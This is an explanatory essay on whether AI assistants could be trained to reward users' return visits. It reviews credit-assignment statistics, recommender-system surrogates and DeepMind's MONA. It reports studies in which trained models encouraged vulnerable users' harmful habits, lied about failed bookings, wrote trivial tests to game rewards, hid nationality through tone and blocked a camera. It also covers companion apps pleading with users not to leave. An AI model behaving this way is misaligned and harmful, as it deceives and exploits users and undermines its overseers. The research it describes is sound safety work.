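OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as a record of preferences, projects and constraints, not of which responses brought people back. Even if the memory did record that, the model would act on it only if it had been instructed or trained to seek return visits. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning describes a rule that works without such an instruction or training, because it raises the score of any action with a high stored cumulative reward.

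## Why is it hard to credit a response for what a user does weeks later?

A record of past returns helps an agent only if each return is matched to the action that produced it. This is fairly easy when the task is to find customer reviews on a shopping site, because the agent succeeds or fails within minutes. It is much harder to tell how much one chat reply contributed to the user still being a customer a month later. Some of the obstacles shrink as a company gains users, while others are rules that the company sets for itself and could drop.

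### One return visit, a hundred responses

Suppose a user gets 100 responses this week and opens the assistant again next week. An algorithm whose only signal is her return has to give all 100 responses the same credit, including any that misled her. The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of an agent whose one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

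When a computer can simulate the task, researchers can compare individual steps as well as whole attempts. Step comparisons show more precisely which decision mattered, but they are noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the two, weighting them at each step by how improbable the model's own output was. The method beat its competitors on simulated household chores and online shopping. But researchers can run a simulated task many times, which they can't do with a month of a real user's activity.

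### How many users would a company need?

Suppose a company shows one kind of response to one group of users and another kind to a second group, then compares how many in each group come back. To detect a difference of d, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual share of people who come back, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is largest when p is one half. The 2 accounts for random variation in both groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because d is squared, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes 100 times as many people.

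The rates and differences in this table are invented, but plausible.

| What the test compares | Usual rate (p) | Difference (d) | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up for two kinds of response | 50% | 5 points | 1,600 ratings |
| Weekly return, two whole models | 60% | 1 point | 38,000 users |
| Weekly return, one response changed | 60% | 0.1 points | 3.8 million users |
| Weekly return, one response changed | 60% | 0.01 points | 376 million users |

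Even if users rate only one response in a hundred, the thumbs-up test needs only 160,000 responses per group. For return visits, the last row may be more realistic than the one above it, because if a new model raises the return rate by 1 percentage point and each user sees 100 of its responses, the average response contributes only 0.01 points.

A release test measures the combined effect of all those responses, whereas training on individual responses requires dividing that effect among them. This gives companies a purely statistical reason to use return visits to compare finished versions but base the training reward on clicks or rankings, as OpenAI and Meta did.

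Training is less difficult than these figures suggest, though. They show what it takes to be confident about one response, and a training algorithm doesn't need to be confident about any of them. It adds up many weak, noisy updates, and the errors tend to cancel while the consistent effects build up.

Suppose the model flatters the user in a random half of its responses, and each flattering response raises the chance of a return by 0.01 percentage points. Each user then supplies 100 small experiments instead of one, and the total number of users needed falls from about 750 million to about 7.5 million, assuming that the effects add up. Giving each user either an always-flattering or a never-flattering model would require only about 75,000 users. But large assistants have hundreds of millions of users, so a test with 7.5 million is feasible. The same users can also provide evidence about other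 traits, as long as those traits vary independently.

A model could learn only fairly coarse patterns this way. Praise occurs in millions of conversations, so its effect on return visits would be detectable. But too few conversations involve a recently bereaved user who is also worried about money to show what is best to say to them.

### People come back for other reasons

A user may return for reasons unrelated to the response, such as upcoming exams or an outage at a rival service. Cai and colleagues encountered this problem at Kuaishou, where social events and weekends affected how soon people reopened the app, and very active users came back quickly whatever the system recommended.

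Weekends and outages mostly add noise, which more data reduces. Differences between users are more dangerous because they can produce a consistent error. If an assistant jokes more with people who already talk to it every day, jokes will tend to precede return visits, and a naive algorithm will attribute those users' existing loyalty to the jokes. More data of this kind would only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong conclusion.

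Kuaishou's system divides the actual wait before a user's next visit by a predicted wait, so that training depends on whether users return sooner or later than expected, not on how often they usually visit. It also trains separate policies for more and less active users. In the simulator, these changes and some extra rewards for immediate feedback cut the average wait from 1.96 days to 1.89, a larger reduction than raising the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.9 produced.

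Adjustments like these can fail. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, published by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues in August 2026, summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, on how listeners respond to advertising. Statistical methods that relied on ordinary usage data often gave inaccurate estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes even got its direction wrong. Random variation is safer, and a chatbot already has some because it samples its responses.

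### The model changes before the result arrives

A company may replace a model before its effect on return visits appears. Cursor could replace its model more than 30 times in a week, and Meta released a new one about once a month. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half of its final size.

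If the effect grows along an exponential curve, only about 15% of it is visible after seven days. A change that will eventually raise the return rate by 1 percentage point will have raised it by only 0.15 points by then, and detecting that takes 1.7 million users per group instead of 38,000. Chatbots may follow a different curve.

For training, the delay creates a second problem. By the time a user's behaviour in March reveals what February's responses did, the company is training a different model, which might never give those responses. Reinforcement learning can still use the old data if it reweights it. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to give a certain response, an example with that response counts 1.1 times. When the outcome follows a whole series of responses, the weights multiply:

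w = [π_new(a₁) / π_old(a₁)] × [π_new(a₂) / π_old(a₂)] × …

Suppose an update makes each response 10% more or 10% less likely, at random. After 100 responses, the reweighted data provides about 37% as much information as the same amount of fresh data. After 1,000 responses, it provides about 1/21,000 as much, because a few users with enormous weights dominate the average. The 10% figure is a mild assumption, since a single update can make a response of several hundred tokens many times more or less likely.

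Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, when they trained a music recommender on recorded listening. They kept only a limited number of the ratios, which makes the estimates less noisy but also less accurate on average. Keeping several ratios gave a higher estimated reward than keeping one. But they counted reward only up to the end of a session, and they evaluated the recommender with offline estimates instead of live listeners.

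Even at Kuaishou, where rewards arrive within hours or days, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm was unstable in live use. Cai and colleagues stabilised their algorithm by giving less weight to data that fitted the current policy poorly. An assistant maker could avoid this mismatch between data and policy by keeping some users on one version for two months, but those users would be left with an outdated assistant.

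### The records may no longer connect

To use a later visit as a reward, a developer has to know that the person who chatted on Monday is the one who came back the following Tuesday. Anthropic tells users of its assistant Claude that when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. It says it separates this feedback from user and customer IDs before using it. Without the ID, a training team can learn from the rated conversation but can't look up what the same person did a week later.

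Privacy filtering blocks cross-session credit only if a company removes the user's ID before recording what the user did later. A company could instead wait seven days, add a label that records whether the user returned, and then remove the ID. The training team could then see whether the user returned without knowing who the user was.

### How recommender systems avoid the wait

Medical researchers sometimes measure cholesterol instead of waiting years to see who has a heart attack. Online platforms similarly use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. A surrogate can be based on one measure or on a model trained to predict the later outcome from many. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, states that this approach assumes a change affects the long-term outcome only through the early behaviour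 that the company measures.

At Spotify, the delayed outcome was how much people listened to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to avoid waiting the full period, and a longer paper of the same name (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reported live results. The model learns how early listening relates to later listening from the complete 60-day histories of older podcasts. It then updates its estimate for a new podcast every day based on whether listeners return.

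In simulations with 200 podcasts, rewarding a return on the second day worked badly, and waiting for the full 60 days was no better until those days had passed. The daily estimates did almost as well as an imaginary system that knew the outcome immediately. Spotify then compared the method with a system that waited for complete data in a two-month A/B test. Each recommendation of a recently released podcast led to over 50% more days of listening in the next 60 days. Across all podcasts the gain was 7%, although people discovered slightly fewer podcasts per recommendation. Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners.

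Spotify's problem is easier than a chatbot's in one respect, because the company can link a podcast played on day 40 to the user's discovery of that podcast. Most return visits to an assistant have no such link to an earlier response. Some do, as when a user reopens the outline of a novel that the assistant helped her write, and a developer could start with those.

Pinterest has to credit recommendations for visits with no such connection. Wang and colleagues first looked for behaviour that came before a lasting change of habit. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two. After the researchers allowed for how many images each person had seen, people who clicked on more images were less likely to make this change, although the unadjusted data had suggested the opposite. Saving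 images and following chains of related ones remained good signs.

In their July 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues report that rewarding these deeper sessions raised the number of successful sessions, in which users do something such as save or search, by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The gains were small, but the tests lasted only three to four weeks, and the company has since extended the method to search, related images and notifications.

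For one of the surrogates, Pinterest penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second. The overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. Many of them decide faster whether an image interests them, so the rule had counted some of their normal browsing as rejection. Shortening the threshold to half a second for those users fixed the problem, and successful sessions rose by 0.16%.

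There is some debate about how far a company can trust surrogates in general. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that a change that helps in the short term rarely does harm in the long term. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of tests. Workshop participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the short-term value of the same metric. A company could therefore learn a good deal about an assistant's return rate next year from its return rate this week.

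But the exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery may also increase activity at first and reduce it later. If so, a reward based on early behaviour would encourage flattery that even a company interested only in keeping its customers would want to avoid.

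### What would stop an assistant maker from doing the same?

An assistant maker has the chats, a record of which users came back, and language models that can learn to predict returns from chats. Slingshot trained Ash, a mental health chatbot, on predicted returns, which shows that the approach can work. The main technical difficulty is that a language model is better than a recommender system at exploiting mistakes in the prediction.

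Kuaishou's policy chooses eight numbers between 0 and 4 that set the weights on predictions such as watch time and likes. However much it is trained, it can only rank videos that other people made. A chatbot writes its own text, so training can lead it to wording that the predictor overrates and no user would want. For example, if the reward were the predicted chance that the user replies within ten minutes, one of the signals Meta tried, the model could learn to end every answer with a question. That would get more replies without making anyone more likely to return next month.

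Recommender companies have a milder version of this problem. One workshop participant warned that engagement after seven days may predict engagement after 60 days only until someone starts sending a notification every seven days. Then the early figure rises and no longer predicts the later one.

Nie and colleagues describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. At Meta, the signals remained noisy despite heavy filtering, and the researchers preferred annotators' rankings because they could control the quality of those rankings. An experienced team found the method difficult in 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't rule out later success. A developer can retrain the predictor on each new model's chats, limit how far each update moves the policy, and check the results in live tests.

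A return visit may also not be worth rewarding. Someone who opens Kuaishou more often is probably enjoying the videos, but someone who asks an assistant the same tax question three times has returned twice because the first answer was bad. A company that charges a monthly fee might even prefer customers who get what they need in fewer visits, because every response costs money to generate. Both points weaken the commercial case for rewarding visits, though a company could reward predicted subscription renewals instead.

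### Dividing credit among the turns of a conversation

The most relevant work on dialogue covers a much shorter period. *MICA*, the March 2026 method for emotional support, uses simulated conversations of up to 15 or 30 turns. After each reply, a judge model updates three scores for what the user still needs, such as understanding or comfort. If φ is the distance between these scores and a state in which all the needs are met, the reward for a reply is

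r = φ(before the reply) − φ(after the reply)

Suppose the distance goes from 10 to 8, then up to 9, and then down to 5. The three replies get rewards of 2, −1 and 4. The second reply may have raised a painful subject that the third one resolved, so *MICA* also computes the sum of current and future rewards, discounted by γ = 0.95. For the second reply, that sum is −1 + 0.95 × 4 = 2.8. Training rescales the immediate reward and the discounted sum and gives them equal weight, so a reply that increases the distance at first can still get credit for the progress it made possible.

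On a test of long supportive conversations, this method raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 68.9 to 84.2. The model scored 73.6 when trained with the sum of the same rewards assigned to every turn, and 78.3 when trained on the immediate rewards alone. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because the researchers adapted the training environment from it. On a separate test of emotional intelligence, the score rose only from 74.0 to 75.7.

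The researchers name the need for frequent feedback as a key limitation. In the simulation, a judge reports the user's state after every reply, whereas a real user who closes the app provides no feedback until she opens it again. A prediction of whether she will return could serve as a surrogate. If a model predicted a 60% chance of return before a response and 63% after it, the response could immediately get credit for the 3-percentage-point increase, without having to share one outcome among a hundred responses. A developer could build this from existing methods, but any errors in the predictions would also make the credit wrong.

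### Limits that a developer chooses

Apart from these obstacles, a company can also choose not to reward distant effects. *MONA*, from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes this approach by training a model only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect an action to be, so the model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

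In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so trivial that almost any code would pass. Short-sighted training did not reward the model for making its next step easier, and the resulting code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality in its summaries but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The short-sighted version did not use nationality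 in its decisions. In a third experiment, on a simple grid, an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice.

The variation on the loan experiment that matters most for return visits replaced the forecast with a real result. The researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's success as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. The researchers conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good, and never on what it led to.

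By that rule, an assistant maker couldn't count a return visit as approval, even if each training episode were a single response. Predicting return visits would also be risky if the maker kept retraining the predictor on the latest model's results, because those results would then influence the approval after a delay. Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with *RLHS*'s use of simulated outcomes. They think it is safer to ask for a forecast and to deal with flattery by helping people evaluate single responses better.

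Short-sighted training doesn't remove the immediate reward for flattery or the incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. A model trained this way also won't discover good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. The researchers didn't recommend this training for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and suggested better monitoring instead.

Standard RLHF is already short-sighted because it scores one reply at a time, though Meta, at least, did this for convenience and not for safety. Developers have less reason to keep a limit they chose for convenience as the alternatives get easier. Every doubling of an assistant's users makes the smallest effect a company can detect about 30% smaller, and better simulated users would make longer episodes easier to run. A developer who wanted to keep ignoring later sessions would then need a rule against rewarding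 the model for what users do in them.

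## Does manipulative behaviour show that the incentive is present?

Developers publish little about their reward signals, so people try to infer them from how assistants behave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users explained the same flattering behaviour in different ways. Many blamed a business decision to keep them engaged, while others blamed human raters who reward agreement, or training text full of people who prefer validation to facts.

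A manipulative reply has at least five possible causes:

- The model imitates manipulative people in its training text.
- The developer, or whoever wrote the chatbot's character, told it to act that way.
- Training rewarded replies that pleased the user within one conversation.
- The company released the version that kept people most engaged.
- Training used cross-session credit.

A single false statement can have several possible causes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with the user, or the user's false belief may serve an objective such as keeping the user engaged.

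Manipulation is evidence of cross-session credit only if it is more likely with that credit than without it. Suppose 10% of assistants are trained with cross-session credit, and 80% of those manipulate users, compared with 60% of the rest. Seeing an assistant manipulate someone then raises the probability that it was trained with such credit from 10% to only 13%. These numbers are invented, but experiments give some idea of how easily manipulation arises without cross-session credit.

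### Manipulation from one or two replies

Williams and colleagues (November 2024) built four simulated settings to study what happens when training rewards a model for users' ratings in very short conversations.

| Setting | Situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Up to 2 | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
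| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Up to 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a loaded political question | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes the first group's replies more likely and the second group's less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations.

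Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and offered advice on avoiding detection. Harmful behaviour also rose when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The reward covered at most two replies. The researchers also tried conversations of up to 10 turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with shorter conversations. They still expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective once training methods improve. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation can arise without cross-session credit, but it doesn't measure how much more manipulation such credit would cause.

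### How the model found the 2% who were vulnerable

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made most users reward good advice and a minority reward harmful encouragement. They gave the model background notes, presented as its memory of the user, with hints about who was gullible or overly dependent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give the others appropriate advice.

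A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 3 points higher than a good one, and other users rate it 4 points lower. If v is the share of vulnerable users and the model can't tell the two groups apart, harmful replies raise the average rating only when

3v > 4(1 − v)

which means v must exceed 57%. If the model can tell them apart, harming the vulnerable users raises the average rating however few of them there are.

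The model didn't need notes about gullibility to target vulnerable users. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another version, both groups started with identical notes and messages, so the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

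This assistant read each person's stored history, singled out vulnerable users, and behaved well with everyone else. To an observer, that would look like a long-term plan to exploit people, but training had rewarded the assistant only for ratings within the conversation. Asking the model for its reasons would not have revealed this incentive either. When the researchers had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

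### Safety measures that hid the problem

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, though the harmful training had often barely changed those scores. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe.

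The second remedy used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge missed much of this even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors. This subtler manipulation came from filtering short conversations, though an outsider might mistake it for a sign of long-term planning.

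This early result used simulated users and some artificial rules. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in the advice setting always enjoyed it. The researchers argue that the results still matter if even a few real users reward harmful replies. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which standard RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

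Later work has extended the finding to other kinds of feedback. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and training reinforced the winner. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's 56% of the time. Each audience member chose immediately, and nobody returned for a later session.

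Models can become manipulative for reasons other than reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites studies in which training on bad examples, or interacting with biased users, made models manipulative or dishonest.

### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six commercial companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified 200 final replies from each app.

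The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Some manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at a selfie the user hadn't seen or pleaded not to be abandoned. In role-play, some characters grabbed the user by the arm.

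The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a bot based on GPT-4 and said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60. This was the most effective of the five tactics, and it worked by making people curious. Other tactics made people angry enough to answer back. None of the tactics worked by making the chat more enjoyable, and in a sample of the continued conversations, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

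The 14-fold increase is in messages sent before leaving, not in return visits. A further experiment gives a hint about return visits. In it, another 1,137 people each read one farewell reply from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
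| Hint at something more to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

The last three tactics kept people chatting but made them more inclined to quit. Roughly half of the manipulative replies in the audit used at least one of them. If these intentions predict what users do, training on return visits should have discouraged such replies, whereas a reward for getting one more message would have encouraged them. However, people attached to a companion may react differently from strangers reading a single message.

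### What is known about how the companion apps were trained

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. However, Irvine and colleagues at Chai had described their method in 2023. In the simplest version of their reward model, they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message in the same conversation. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users asked for a different reply. They measured whether people still used the app 30 days later, but only to compare finished systems.

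Under the simplest label, a plain goodbye scores 0 if the user then leaves, and a hook scores 1 if it draws one more message. This would reward keeping users from leaving without counting later visits. Still, of the five apps that manipulated users, Chai did so at the lowest rate, and its methods may have changed in the two years before the audit. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 interview with Replika's chief executive as an example of a company repeatedly retraining on live users' feedback, but that doesn't show how long a period the feedback covers.

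Imitation and instructions could explain much of the behaviour too. Chai had fine-tuned its model on novels and other literature because ordinary conversations made it dull, and fiction often contains dramatic partings. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters that the apps displayed. A character written to be possessive will plead with people to stay, and if users enjoy the drama, it may become popular enough for the app to show it to others. The app would then be selecting characters for engagement without changing the model's weights.

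Meta's training on heart reactions produced the opposite behaviour. Only about 0.1% of its assistant's replies received a heart, and users often gave one as a friendly way to end a conversation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the version trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more of them. That version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

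Chai's label and Meta's hearts both concern what a user does right after a reply, but Chai's label favours keeping the user talking, while Meta's hearts favour ending the chat. Meta's model was rewarded for the goodbye itself, though an outsider who saw only the model's behaviour might think it was giving up engagement now to leave people with a good impression for later.

### Romance and longer conversations

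Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied some of the most serious cases of harm in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026). The 19 people in the study had chat histories that showed signs of delusional thinking and, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to that model because it was sycophantic. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as flattery or claims of sentience, and agreed with the majority of human annotators about 78% of the time.

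For each feature, the researchers estimated how much longer a conversation lasted after a message that contained it. In simplified form, the model is

log(messages remaining) = a + b × feature + c × position in the conversation

where "feature" is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if not. A value of b above 0.69 means that the rest of the conversation is more than twice as long. Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, passed that mark.

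This pattern doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to use romance to keep people talking, because it can arise even when romance has no effect on length. Suppose no message makes a user stay longer. Half of her messages come from evening role-play, where half of all messages are romantic and an average of 60 more follow each message, whether or not it is romantic. The rest come from practical chats, where 2% are romantic and an average of 10 more follow each message. Across all her messages, an average of 58 messages follow a romantic one and 27 follow any other.

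The chatbot may also have been following the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too within its next three messages. A model can learn to do this from romantic fiction or from training to be agreeable.

Even if romance does prolong conversations, the model may have learned the behaviour for another reason. The analysis measures the length of the current conversation, not whether romance brings people back the next day. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research that could establish causes. Their sample includes only people who reported harm, so it can't show how often romance leads to long conversations among users in general.

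Some of the relationships continued across sessions, but often because users kept them going. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. Others devised coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. An attachment can therefore last for months without any training that rewards the model for maintaining it.

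### Which behaviour would point to cross-session credit?

| Cause | Behaviour that fits it | Behaviour that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Familiar drama, present before any reward training | Tactics that appear only once they earn reward |
| Instructions | Large differences between characters that run on the same model | The same tactics under very different instructions |
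| Reward within one conversation | Whatever earns reward now, such as flattery or a longer chat | Accepting less reward now |
| Selection for engagement | Traits that were stronger in the winning version than in its rivals | Traits equally strong in the versions that lost |
| Cross-session credit | Accepting less reward now so that the user relies on the assistant later | Tactics that make users leave for good |

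Suppose a user who often works with spreadsheets asks how to write a formula. An assistant trained on immediate ratings should give her a complete, pleasant answer, while one trained on return visits might give her a formula that works only for today's table and omit the explanation she would need to write the next one herself. She would rate that answer a little lower but have to come back. If 20% of assistants trained with cross-session credit behaved this way and only 1% of others did, seeing this behaviour would raise the probability that an assistant was trained with such credit from 10% to 69%.

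One incomplete answer would prove little, since the model might be bad at explaining or have instructions to be brief. Incomplete answers would be evidence of the incentive only if they recurred where they increase reliance and were absent where they don't. Accepting a lower rating isn't suspicious in itself. A good tutor who makes a student work through a problem also gives up some approval now for the sake of later sessions, but the student ends up needing less help.

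Even a real sacrifice of immediate reward can have other causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* found that selection could make short-sighted learners cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also includes a case of cooperation without selection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike trained a learner with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each move. The learner counted only immediate reward, yet it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to receive the benefit of having cooperated a step earlier when it cooperated again, which made its reward estimates for cooperating and defecting about equal.

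A chatbot could be misled in the same way if it treats each user consistently. Its replies that foster dependence would be rated by users it has already made dependent, who might rate them highly even if a new user would have preferred a candid answer.

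## How do optimists and pessimists read what the labs leave undisclosed?

It is rarely possible to tell from a chatbot's behaviour what its training rewarded, so it helps to read closely the privacy terms, rules for model behaviour and statements of goals that developers publish. These documents make it fairly clear when a company may train on people's chats but much less clear what it rewards, and optimists and pessimists make different assumptions about that.

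### What the terms allow

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on conversations from personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree to share it.

Anthropic used to train Claude on consumer chats only if the user had enabled this. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose whether to allow training by October 8 of that year if they wanted to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model*, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes training depend on a setting called Keep Activity.

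| Company | When it may train on consumer chats | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user turns training off | Until up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Unless the user turns training off | Five years, or 30 days if training is off |
| Google | While Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |

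Any of these periods would be long enough to record whether a user came back a week later. Until a person deletes their account, Google also keeps information about how often they use Gemini. The activity it saves includes product usage, and it uses saved activity to train its models, so its terms seem broad enough to permit a reward based on return visits.

But a policy that allows a lab to use data in some way is weak evidence that the lab does so. Of its uses of chats, Google describes human review in the most detail. Reviewers judge whether responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality and suggest better ones. When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of their earlier chats as context, but these don't show what the person does next. Anthropic said that users' data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help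 it detect misuse, but it didn't explain how it would use the data in the reward.

Meta's paper on AI characters is more specific than the other companies' terms. It describes training on users' filtered chats to increase engagement, but Meta used return visits only in A/B tests. So there is good evidence that companies train on chats, but none of these four has described a reward that depends on a later session.

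### What OpenAI promises not to optimise

OpenAI has made the most explicit promises about engagement. In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that people spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

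When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". But time spent can fall while return visits rise. Suppose a user spends an hour with ChatGPT every Sunday, and a new version gets her to open it for three minutes every day instead. Her weekly time falls from 60 minutes to 21, while her active days rise from one to seven. OpenAI could reward the model for this change without breaking its promise.

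The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is stricter in some ways. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or upgrade sales for the company. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. The rule bars other goals too, but doesn't mention time spent or return visits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same part of the Spec as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

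Someone has to decide which time is beneficial. If OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign of benefit, as it did in August 2025, a reward for return visits might comply with the commitment. A rule about the assistant's goals also doesn't show which habits the reward reinforces. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. It also says the Spec isn't a complete account of its training. None of the changes OpenAI listed when it updated the Spec in August 2026 concerns how it computes rewards.

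In spring 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the August 2025 post, the company wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say what those measures were or whether they affected training.

### The optimists' argument

Part of the optimists' argument comes from OpenAI, which wrote in August 2025 that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company's motives.

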